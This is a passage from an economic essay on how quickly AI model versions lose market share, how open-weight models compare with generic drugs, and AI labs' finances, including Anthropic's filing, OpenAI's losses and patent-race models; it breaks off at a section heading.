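Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard economic model of choice. Each buyer compares every version on sale and picks the one that suits it best, with some random variation in taste. If versions A and B have capabilities *k*_A and *k*_B and prices *p*_A and *p*_B, and are otherwise alike, the ratio of their shares of tokens is

*s*_A ÷ *s*_B = e^(*θ* × (*k*_A − *k*_B)) × (*p*_B ÷ *p*_A)^*λ*.

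The number *θ* measures how much buyers care about capability, and *λ* measures how much they care about price. Capability is measured in standard deviations across the versions on sale, and the best available version improves by about one standard deviation a year. The sales data give a *θ* of 2.74 and a *λ* of 0.69, so a version one standard deviation better than another sells about 15 times as many tokens at the same price. Halving a version's price raises its sales relative to other versions by only about 60%.

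The price estimate is much less certain than the capability estimate. Nobody ran an experiment that varied prices, so the figure comes mainly from comparing expensive versions with cheap ones. If the expensive ones have advantages that the tests don't measure, buyers care more about price than 0.69 implies. Zhang and colleagues' other methods give values of *λ* as high as about 2. To sell as much as the leader, a version one standard deviation behind would have to be about 53 times cheaper if *λ* is 0.69, but only about four times cheaper if it is 2.

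The model also predicts how fast a version will lose share. If *s* is the version's share and its competitors improve by *g* standard deviations a year, the share falls by

*θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

log points a year. A typical frontier version has 1.6% of the market in its first year, and *g* is 1.03, so the prediction is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 log points. Using a separate method that relies on neither *θ* nor *g*, Zhang and colleagues found that other products took 2.56 log points.

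The prediction also implies that model versions should lose share faster in uses where buyers care more about capability, and the data mostly support this.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share of that use |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks |
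| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |

Across all twelve uses in the study, the measured decline averaged 0.96 times the prediction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.10. The clear exception is translation, where the predicted loss is about 3% a week but versions kept their share for the whole year. Zhang and colleagues think that translation customers are still adopting a version months after its release. Customers may also have little reason to leave a model that already translates well enough. Half of the classified tokens go to programming, so the 96% figure mostly reflects how quickly coding tools change models.

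### Who takes the lost share

To find out where the customers went, Zhang and colleagues used versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had unchanged prices as a baseline, assuming that these versions' own appeal stayed constant. If their combined share fell in a given week, the alternatives must have improved, and the sales data show which products gained.

By this method, newer versions from other developers took 84% of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year, and the developer's own newer versions took 14%. The 14% is probably too low, because customers who already use Anthropic's tools, for example, are more likely to switch to another Claude model. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, competitors' share of the loss fell to 79% and the developer's own newer versions' share rose to 36%. These add up to more than 100% because this calculation also counts some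 gains by the old version itself.

These figures come from only 28 versions, and the 95% interval for competitors' share runs from 63% to 112%. They also depend on which versions count as unchanged. If only those at least a year old do, competitors' share falls to 53%, although the first year of the data has no versions that old.

The study also cannot easily link the losses to particular releases. A leading version faces 48 to 74 comparable releases by other developers over its life, more than one every two weeks. Its share falls by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after such a release, but it also falls by 0.24 in the rare four-week periods without one. These similar declines seem to suggest that the releases make little difference. Zhang and colleagues reply that, even in periods without a release, customers are usually still moving to versions released earlier. They estimate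 that buyers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of a move. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the case for competitors causing the losses depends on the accounting method rather than on what happens after each release.

### A developer's lead lasts longer

A lab that trains a model also gains data, methods and infrastructure that it can use for the next one. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate the value of a model version from the value of the developer's ability to build more models. They measured a developer's lead as the capability of its best released model minus the average for the five leading developers, and looked at 47 releases that noticeably increased that lead. On average, the lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year.

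From these and similar measurements, they estimate that a lead shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. At that rate, it loses 39–50% of its size each year and halves every 12 to 17 months, whereas a version's share halves in under three months. The rate is uncertain, and one estimate has a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42 log points a year. But even 1.42 is well below the lowest rate for versions, so the evidence that a lead outlasts any one version is fairly strong.

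Anthropic, for example, earned more than any other developer on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that ranged from a third to two thirds. It kept its position by replacing old versions with new ones, and its typical frontier version came out one week after a competitor's. By the study's formula, a leading developer that stopped releasing models while its competitors continued would lose 87% of its share in a year (2.07 log points).

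### Falling share and steady revenue

A version of an AI model can lose most of its market share and still bring in about as much money if the market grows fast enough. Suppose customers spend $10 million a week through a marketplace and one version gets 20% of that, or $2 million. If a year later they spend $120 million a week and the version's share is 1.7%, it still earns about $2 million a week.

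Total paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. Under a slightly different definition of a frontier version, the fall was 39%. Economists measure depreciation by market share because market growth helps old and new versions alike. The owner of an old version gains from this growth, but the version is still worth far less than a new one sold on the same day.

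OpenRouter also grew faster than the labs. Its revenue rose twelvefold in a year, while at the rates in the study, OpenAI's total revenue would have roughly tripled and Anthropic's would have grown about 4.5-fold. At the labs' growth rates, the same loss of share would have cut a version's revenue by 67–78%. Steady revenue on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence of how much a lab can expect an old version to earn overall.

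The marketplace's growth may not continue either. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Prices fell quickly over the same period. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid use grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November, while spending grew only 7.6-fold. In the latest four-week comparison, use rose 39% and spending hardly changed. If spending stays flat, a version that loses half its share in 12 weeks will also lose half its revenue.

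### Buyers who can leave

OpenRouter's customers are mostly companies and individuals who build applications, and many use several models at once. They chose a service whose main advantage is easy switching between models. The data don't include large firms with negotiated contracts or people who use a lab's own chatbot.

Agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a task, have made switching even easier because a company that runs one can change the model for all its users at once. OpenRouter reports that agents sent 79% of its tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that a new frontier version typically joins an application's ten most-used models a week after it reaches the marketplace.

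*周Token消耗榜*, a weekly ranking by the Chinese outlet DoNews (2026), reports that weekly use of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash model fell by about 55%, from 13.7 trillion tokens to 6.2 trillion, when its free period ended. It also reports that in the same week many customers moved from one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to a newer one, partly because the newer version worked through the same connection and they didn't have to change any code. The ease of switching that led customers to leave MiniMax also helped DeepSeek keep its own.

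Model versions probably lose value more slowly among large firms, which have more to check before switching. A bank that has spent months testing one model on its own documents may not find it worthwhile to move to a slightly better one. Zhang and colleagues expect versions to lose value faster in chatbots, where the lab itself usually changes the default model on the day of a release. They have no data on large firms or chatbots, so 96% could be too high or too low for the market as a whole.

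### Are open-weight models generics?

Tunguz's comparison of cheap Chinese models to generic drugs fits best on price. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) uses OpenRouter's data for October 2026, when a million tokens cost an average of $0.52 from closed models and $0.084 from open ones. This 84% discount is close to the 79% that the FDA found for drugs with four generic makers.

Open models have also gained a large share of use. They handled 32% of paid tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026 and 70% in October. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that they handled 56% of tokens in August on another marketplace, run by the software company Vercel. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models that month were open, seven of them Chinese. But these marketplaces attract customers who are willing to switch models, and Tunguz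 wrote in June that open models were still only a fraction of overall inference.

The comparison works less well for spending. Closed models processed three in ten paid tokens on OpenRouter in October but accounted for 72% of spending. They cost 6.2 times as much as open models, up from 4.3 times in January. Nicolas argues that customers wouldn't pay this premium if open and closed models were interchangeable.

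Average prices exaggerate the premium for closed models because they compare different kinds of models. In DoNews's ranking, the two most-used models were small, cheap open ones from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, so the average open token may come from a less capable model than the average closed one. The price gap is smaller at the top of the market. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much. That 40% discount is much smaller than the discount on a typical generic drug.

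An open-weight model also isn't a copy of a closed one, as a generic is of a brand-name drug, so it may match the closed model at one task and fall well short at another. According to Mozilla, Moonshot's open Kimi K3 led the rankings for building websites, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat it by 92 points in a comparison of professional work. On the standard scale for such ratings, that means graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider on a test of finding several facts in a very long text, where Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro scored 41%.

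A generic drug maker can look up when a patent expires and prepare for years, but nobody knows in advance when an open-weight model will reach a given level of capability. Estimates of the delay vary with the test used to measure it.

Epoch AI put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months, up from its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

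*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between each open model's release and that of the first closed model with the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on December 3, when it was 93 days behind.

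These figures may understate the lag, because developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap almost twice as large on private tests. The essay also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and that technical faults at those companies can lower the scores, which would overstate the lag.

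Those hosting companies are the closest thing in AI to generic drug manufacturers, because several of them offer exactly the same weights. Zhang and colleagues compared prices for 43 open models offered by both the developer and at least two other companies. The developer charged more than the cheapest host in 86% of cases, and the median developer charged about 3.7 times as much. But hosts don't always undercut the developer. In Tunguz's figures, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for its V3 model, while two American hosts charged $0.21 and $1.25. Hosts usually start competing with an open model's developer within days or weeks of its release, but they don't sell copies of closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

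The timing suggests that open models don't cause most of the decline in closed versions' revenue share. A typical frontier version has already lost well over half of that share by the time an open model catches up, after about four months. Most of that money goes to newer closed versions. Nicolas's figures imply that closed models' share of spending on OpenRouter fell from about 90% in January to 72% in October, much less than the drop for any single version would have been in that time.

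Cheap statins are a better comparison than ibuprofen. After generic versions of Merck's simvastatin reached US pharmacies in 2006, Pfizer's stronger, patented Lipitor kept earning billions of dollars a year until its own protection ended in 2011. Many patients could have used simvastatin, but enough doctors and insurers preferred Lipitor. Closed models can likewise keep earning money while cheaper open models are available, but labs have to replace them every few months, whereas Pfizer could keep selling the same pill. Nicolas calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new model every eight weeks, about half the time open models take to catch up.

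Whether customers will keep paying for the better model depends on what they still can't do with the cheaper one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that open models such as Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Both can be right as long as closed models keep improving. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if every closed developer stopped improving its models while the open alternative kept improving at the frontier's recent pace, each closed developer would lose about 41% of its share a year (0.53 log points).

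## Whether the labs' losses are an investment

A lab that replaces its models every few months has to pay for the next one while it is still selling the current one. It can therefore lose money every year even if every model it sells earns a profit, and lab executives use this argument to present their losses as investments. Outsiders could only estimate the numbers until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared. A US company files this document before it sells shares to the public. Reporters have also obtained many of OpenAI's figures.

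### Profitable models, unprofitable company

Dario Amodei gave a three-year example on Cheeky Pint in which each model costs ten times as much as the one before and brings in twice its cost in the year after the lab trains it.

| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
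| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate company. The models from 2023 and 2024 would then have made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, while the lab lost $8.9 billion over the three years. He thought spending would keep growing until models either couldn't get any larger or stopped improving. The first outcome would leave "a large, very profitable business." In the second, the lab would have gained little from its last round of spending.

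Suppose each generation of models costs *g* times as much as the one before and earns *m* times its own cost a year later. If *C* is this year's training cost, last year's model cost *C* ÷ *g* and earns *m* × *C* ÷ *g* this year. The company's cash for the year is

*C* × (*m* ÷ *g* − 1).

A model pays for itself if *m* is greater than 1, but the lab makes money only if *m* is greater than *g*. With *m* = 2 and *g* = 10, as in the example, the lab loses 80% of *C*. If *g* falls to 1.5 and *m* stays at 2, the lab gains 33% of *C*.

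The earnings in *m* have to be counted after subtracting the cost of answering customers, which Amodei left out of what he called a cartoonish example. If inference takes 40% of revenue, a $100 million model that brings in $200 million has an *m* of 1.2. If inference takes 70%, *m* is 0.6, so the model never pays for itself, and the company would lose money even if its spending stopped growing.

Drug companies face the same condition but wait longer for their revenue. Their research costs grew 8.6% a year for six decades. At that rate, spending multiplies by 2.7 over 12 years, so a company needed to earn about 2.7 times its research costs to pay for the next set of drugs out of sales. The cost of frontier training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, so a lab that earns its money a year later needs to earn about 2.4 times what it spent on a run to pay for the next one.

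The danger in Amodei's example is that the last model, at $10 billion, costs about nine times as much as the two before it combined. If it also earns back twice its cost and the lab holds spending at $10 billion the next year, the lab's cumulative result goes from a loss of $8.9 billion to a gain of $1.1 billion. If it brings in only $5 billion and the lab stops there, the lab ends up $3.9 billion down, although two of its three models earned back twice their cost. A drug company that spreads a steady budget over many candidates doesn't have nearly all its spending to date tied up in the latest one.

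### What GPT-5 earned

Amodei wouldn't give figures for Anthropic's own models. When Collison suggested that models paid for themselves in nine to twelve months, Amodei answered only that the business looked viable model by model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-5, using press reports of the company's finances.

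OpenAI doesn't report revenue for each model, so one estimate covers everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up roughly all of that. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under their deal.

They then compared the gross profit with research spending. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research in the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. On these numbers *m* is 0.4, far below Amodei's 2. Even if OpenAI's research spending had stopped growing, the company would have lost 60% of what it spent on research.

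The result depends on which research and which sales one assigns to GPT-5, and Sevilla and colleagues admit there is no clean way to do this. Some of the $5 billion went into later models, and some customers kept using GPT-5 after December. But the revenue includes sales of older models, and the $5 billion leaves out the work on o1 and o3 that GPT-5 built on. At the same gross profit of $500 million a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

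Free users account for a large part of the shortfall. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went to serving paying customers. If the cost of free use counts as marketing, the gross margin on that year's $13.1 billion of revenue was about 66% instead of 33%, which suggests that paid use was quite profitable. Even without the cost of free use, OpenAI's gross profit during GPT-5's four months would have been at most about $4 billion, which is less than it had spent on research.

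### How quickly a model has to earn

The hypothetical patented drug paid for itself with yearly sales of only 18% of its cost. A model version loses customers so quickly that it has to earn much more at the start. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% gross margin, its annualized revenue soon after launch has to be roughly 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of where such multiples come from. Suppose a version starts with revenue of *R* a year and keeps a share *h* of it as gross profit. If its revenue then shrinks at a steady rate *d* and investors want a return of *r*, both in log points a year, its lifetime gross profit is worth *h* × *R* ÷ (*d* + *r*) at launch. It recovers a development cost *D* only if

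*R* ÷ *D* ≥ (*d* + *r*) ÷ *h*.

At a 60% margin, multiples of 2.6 to 3.1 correspond to a *d* + *r* of about 1.6 to 1.9, so revenue falls by around four-fifths a year. Market share falls faster, but market growth offsets part of the loss. If the market stopped growing, a version that lost 96% of its revenue a year would need starting revenue of about 5.5 times its cost.

The margin matters just as much. At 30%, the multiple rises to between 5.2 and 6.2, and at 85% it drops to around 2. While GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company's revenue ran at about $17 billion a year, 3.4 times the $5 billion of research spending. That would have been enough at a 60% margin but was far too little at the 30% OpenAI earned.

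### Gross margins

Serving customers costs a lab far more than making pills costs a drug company, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that this difference has become much smaller for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, its cost of revenue, mainly the cost of serving customers, was $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, a gross margin of about 85%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The cost had risen 135% in a year while revenue rose about fourteenfold, so the margin in the first half of 2025 was about 12%.

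Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, presents the 85% margin as an answer to people who doubted that labs could make money from inference. It is higher than the 70–80% that Sevilla and colleagues consider typical for software. The speed of the change calls for some caution, since Anthropic had projected a margin of around 40% in December 2025. Anthropic's efficiency may have improved that much, or the company may have counted costs differently in the two figures. Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens it serves, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from cheaper inference and how much from customers buying more expensive models.

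A lab's gross margin depends on whom it serves as well as on how cheaply it can run a model. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, which probably helps its margin. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. For example, investors might lend $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion in exchange for the right to 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, that right is worth $9 billion, and accounting rules require the company to record a loss of $8 billion. No cash leaves the company, and the loss is large only because the company has become more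 valuable.

Cash figures give a more useful picture. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $3.93 billion from its operations in the first half and spent $482 million on equipment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its losses up to that point had used only about $10 billion of investors' money.

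Anthropic added its third-quarter results a week after the first filing. The table combines the figures in both documents. The quarterly computing costs are calculated from the company's totals and growth rates.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
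| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | About −12% | 19% | 15% |

In the fourth quarter of 2025, each dollar Anthropic spent on computing brought in only about 67 cents. Its revenue then grew much faster than its computing bill for two quarters, and more slowly in the third. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

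In Amodei's formula, *m* ÷ *g* is this year's gross profit divided by this year's research spending. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's gross profit was about $13.9 billion and its research spending was $9.74 billion, a ratio of 1.4. Sales staff, administration and other operating costs came to about $4.8 billion more. Deducting them from gross profit lowers the ratio to about 0.9, which explains why the company was close to breaking even.

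Calculating *m* from there requires knowing how long Anthropic's research spending takes to bring in revenue. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If the delay is about six months and research spending doubles in that time, as it would if it grew fourfold a year like the computing bill, *m* is about 1.9 even after other operating costs. This rough estimate is very close to the 2 in Amodei's example. On this evidence, Anthropic's models pay for themselves, and the company roughly breaks even because its growing spending uses up about as much as they earn.

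Investors are paying for much more than Anthropic's current profit. The company sold shares in November at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is almost 150 times its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating profit. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

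### What adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic's adjusted figures exclude the cost of the shares it gives employees as pay and the shares it uses to match their donations. In the first half of 2026, excluding these and similar items turned an operating loss of $693 million into an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion. In the third quarter, the exclusions came to about $3.1 billion, two thirds of it from the donation program.

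Share-based pay costs the company no cash, but shareholders bear the cost because their stake in the company shrinks. An engineer who received no shares would ask for a higher salary. Labs compete fiercely for researchers, so this cost is unlikely to go away and should be included when judging whether a model pays for itself. The donation charge is easier to exclude, since Anthropic could end the program without making its models any worse.

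The adjusted figures also do not show how Anthropic obtains its computing. Until recently it mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of chips and other hardware from Broadcom on five-year leases. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that accountants treat these leases more like an investment in equipment and spread the cost over time. Under US rules, part of the cost of such a lease can count as interest, which is not deducted from operating profit. Anthropic's operating profit could therefore improve even if the company pays no less for its chips.

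Drug companies have to record the cost of a trial as an expense while it runs, even if the drug will earn money for a decade. Their accounts therefore make research look less like an investment than it is. An AI lab, by contrast, can spread the cost of the chips it uses for research over several years.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI was still a private company in early December 2026, so its figures come from documents it gave to investors, which The Wall Street Journal reported on in November. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, but the Journal described it as far from profitable, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter.

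That loss is also an adjusted figure. It excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which would bring the total to $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), in which the Chinese financial outlet 金融界 relays the Journal's report. The outlet also warns against treating the operating loss as the cash OpenAI used, because the two follow different accounting rules.

The trend is somewhat better than the loss suggests. OpenAI lost about $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Between those quarters, its revenue grew by almost half and its costs by about a quarter. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even in about a year, after losing roughly another $29 billion, but its revenue would have to grow almost fivefold in that year. If revenue only tripled each year, the pace Sevilla and colleagues observed, and costs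 kept growing at their third-quarter rate, OpenAI would take a little over three years to break even.

The writer Ed Zitron published OpenAI's 2025 results, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gross profit that year was about $4.3 billion and its research spending $15 billion. The ratio of gross profit to research spending, *m* ÷ *g*, was therefore about 0.3, compared with 1.4 for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

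A ratio that low could come from profitable models and very fast growth in spending, as in Amodei's example, where it is 0.2. It could also come from models that don't earn back their costs. OpenAI's annual accounts don't show which is the case, so the GPT-5 estimate is useful. It suggests that OpenAI's models weren't recovering their costs in 2025, so slower growth in spending would not have been enough to make the company profitable. The margin may have improved since then, as it has at Anthropic, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said in November that businesses now provide more than half of its revenue.

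### Mature drug companies and young biotech firms

Large drug companies fund their research from sales of older drugs. The industry spends 27 cents on research per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 and about $1.15 at OpenAI in 2025. The gap between the drug companies and Anthropic is smaller than the labs' reputation for losing money suggests, and Anthropic's ratio is falling as its revenue grows.

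If a drug company stopped all research tomorrow, its profits would rise at once and stay high until its patents expired. Its research is an investment in the usual sense, because the company could stop and live off its existing products. An AI lab couldn't do this for long. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would lose most of its market share within a year, which means that much of its research only preserves its current sales.

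If a lab has to train a new model every few months to keep its existing customers, that part of its training cost is an operating expense, like an airline's repairs to its planes. The lab can't leave it out when showing how profitable its old models are. Amodei is right that a model can earn more than it cost, but that doesn't mean the lab could stop paying for the next one and keep the profit.

Biotech firms are the closer comparison for a lab's early years, since most have nothing to sell. Moderna, founded in 2010, lost money every year through 2020, about $2.2 billion in total. Its first commercial product, a Covid-19 vaccine, then earned it a profit of $12.2 billion in 2021, so investors who had treated the earlier losses as an investment turned out to be right. But demand for the vaccine fell, which Moderna's patents couldn't prevent, and the company kept spending on research into new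 products. In 2023 it lost $4.7 billion.

OpenAI has moved beyond that stage, because it has had products on sale for years. At the third quarter's rate, it takes less than three weeks to lose as much as Moderna did in its first decade. A biotech firm's investors have to judge a product that doesn't exist yet, and they get new evidence each time a trial ends. OpenAI's investors can already see what customers will pay for its models, but they don't know how much research it will always need to do to keep those customers.

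### Computing contracts

Drug companies commit their money in stages and don't have to pay for a Phase 3 trial until they have seen the Phase 2 results. An AI lab has to order computing capacity long before it knows how good its next model will be or how many people will want to use it. Anthropic typically signs its computing contracts 12 to 18 months ahead.

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses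 $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic can avoid some of these payments. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that the company can terminate or that depend on conditions. But Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in the first filing, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue for services it had yet to deliver.

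Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar it spends on computing, it would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, up from a current rate of $68 billion. That would take growth of about 50% a year. Revenue grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone, so the commitments are not reckless if demand keeps rising. If revenue stayed at its current level, though, the contracts would cost $37 billion a year more than the company takes in, even before staff costs.

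Strauss and O'Reilly compare a lab that rents computing capacity to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full. The comparison helps explain how Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in three months. In the third quarter it had too little capacity under long contracts and paid extra to rent more. If it had too much, it would be paying for chips it didn't need. Unused chips keep some value, unlike a failed drug trial, because a lab can use them to train models or serve customers, or possibly sell the capacity. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, other labs would have spare capacity too, and it would sell for little.

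### The skeptics' case

Strauss and O'Reilly, skeptics who direct a project on AI companies' disclosures, accept that Anthropic's underlying business looks very different from its headline loss, but they object that investors can't check whether spending on computing will earn a return. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires oil producers to report how much oil they produce, the average price they get and what a barrel costs to produce. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report the same for tokens.

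They also worry about the labs' ties to the companies that sell them computing. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply it with computing. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each of them or how much it pays them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of it. A supplier that owns part of its customer may charge it less than it charges other customers, or may invest money that the customer then spends on the supplier's computing. The labs' costs might therefore change if their investors lost interest, even if the technology stayed the same.

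Falling prices would weaken the argument more directly, by reducing *m*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new model versions and discounts in customer contracts lowered Anthropic's revenue that quarter by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. The effect is still small, and heavier use easily made up for the lower prices. A lab that has already bought its computing has a strong reason to keep cutting prices when demand is weak, since an idle chip costs about as much as a busy one.

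Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The argument that today's losses will pay off depends on forecasts, so an error of that size gives skeptics another reason for doubt, even if revenue is growing quickly.

Sevilla and colleagues are more hopeful, although they found that GPT-5 didn't recover its costs. They point out that the research behind one model also helps with the next, and that Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year, in 2023. OpenAI's operating losses for 2025 and for the second and third quarters of 2026 already add up to about $42 billion, excluding share-based pay in 2026. Losses that large could still be a good investment, because OpenAI's market may be much larger than Uber's. But Uber didn't have to replace its entire product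 every few months to keep its passengers. How much a lab has to spend on its next model depends largely on how much its rivals spend on theirs.

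## Economic models of patent races

Around 1980, economists began to build mathematical models of firms competing to make the same discovery. In the simplest models, the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, as in a race for a patent. These models show how much of firms' spending is due to rivalry, and when firms spend more than is good for society.

### The basic race

Much of this work builds on Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). Lee and Wilde (1980), in an article with the same main title, changed one assumption about how firms pay for research. The example here follows their version, in which each of *N* firms spends *x* a year until one of them succeeds.

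A firm that spends *x* has a yearly success rate of *h* = *a*√*x*, where *a* measures how easy the discovery is. A rate of 0.25 means a firm working alone would need four years on average. Because of the square root, a firm must spend four times as much to double its rate. The winner receives a prize worth *V*, and all firms discount the future at a rate *r*.

Let *P* be the value to a firm of being in the race. In a year, the firm expects to win *hV* and spends *x*. There is also a chance of about *Nh* that someone succeeds and the race ends, in which case the firm loses *P*. Investors require a return of *rP*, so *rP* = *hV* − *x* − *NhP*, which gives

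*P* = (*hV* − *x*) ÷ (*r* + *Nh*).

Suppose two companies compete for a prize of $10 billion, the discount rate is 10%, and *a*² is 0.08, with money in billions of dollars. Each company chooses the spending that is best for itself, given its rival's success rate *b*. The best choice satisfies

(*r* + *b*) × (*V* − 2*h* ÷ *a*²) = *h*² ÷ *a*².

The companies are identical, so *b* equals *h*, and the condition becomes (0.1 + *h*) × (10 − 25*h*) = 12.5*h*². The solution is a success rate of 0.291, which costs each company $1.06 billion a year. The discovery takes 1.7 years on average, and being in the race is worth $2.71 billion to each company.

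If the two companies planned their research together and shared the prize, each would spend only $305 million a year. The discovery would take 3.2 years on average, but each company's position would be worth $3.05 billion.

They could not rely on an informal agreement to do this. If one company kept to $305 million, the other would do best by spending $871 million. That would raise its value to $3.40 billion and cut its partner's to $2.42 billion, less than the partner would get by racing. Both companies therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

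### Business stealing and unappropriated surplus

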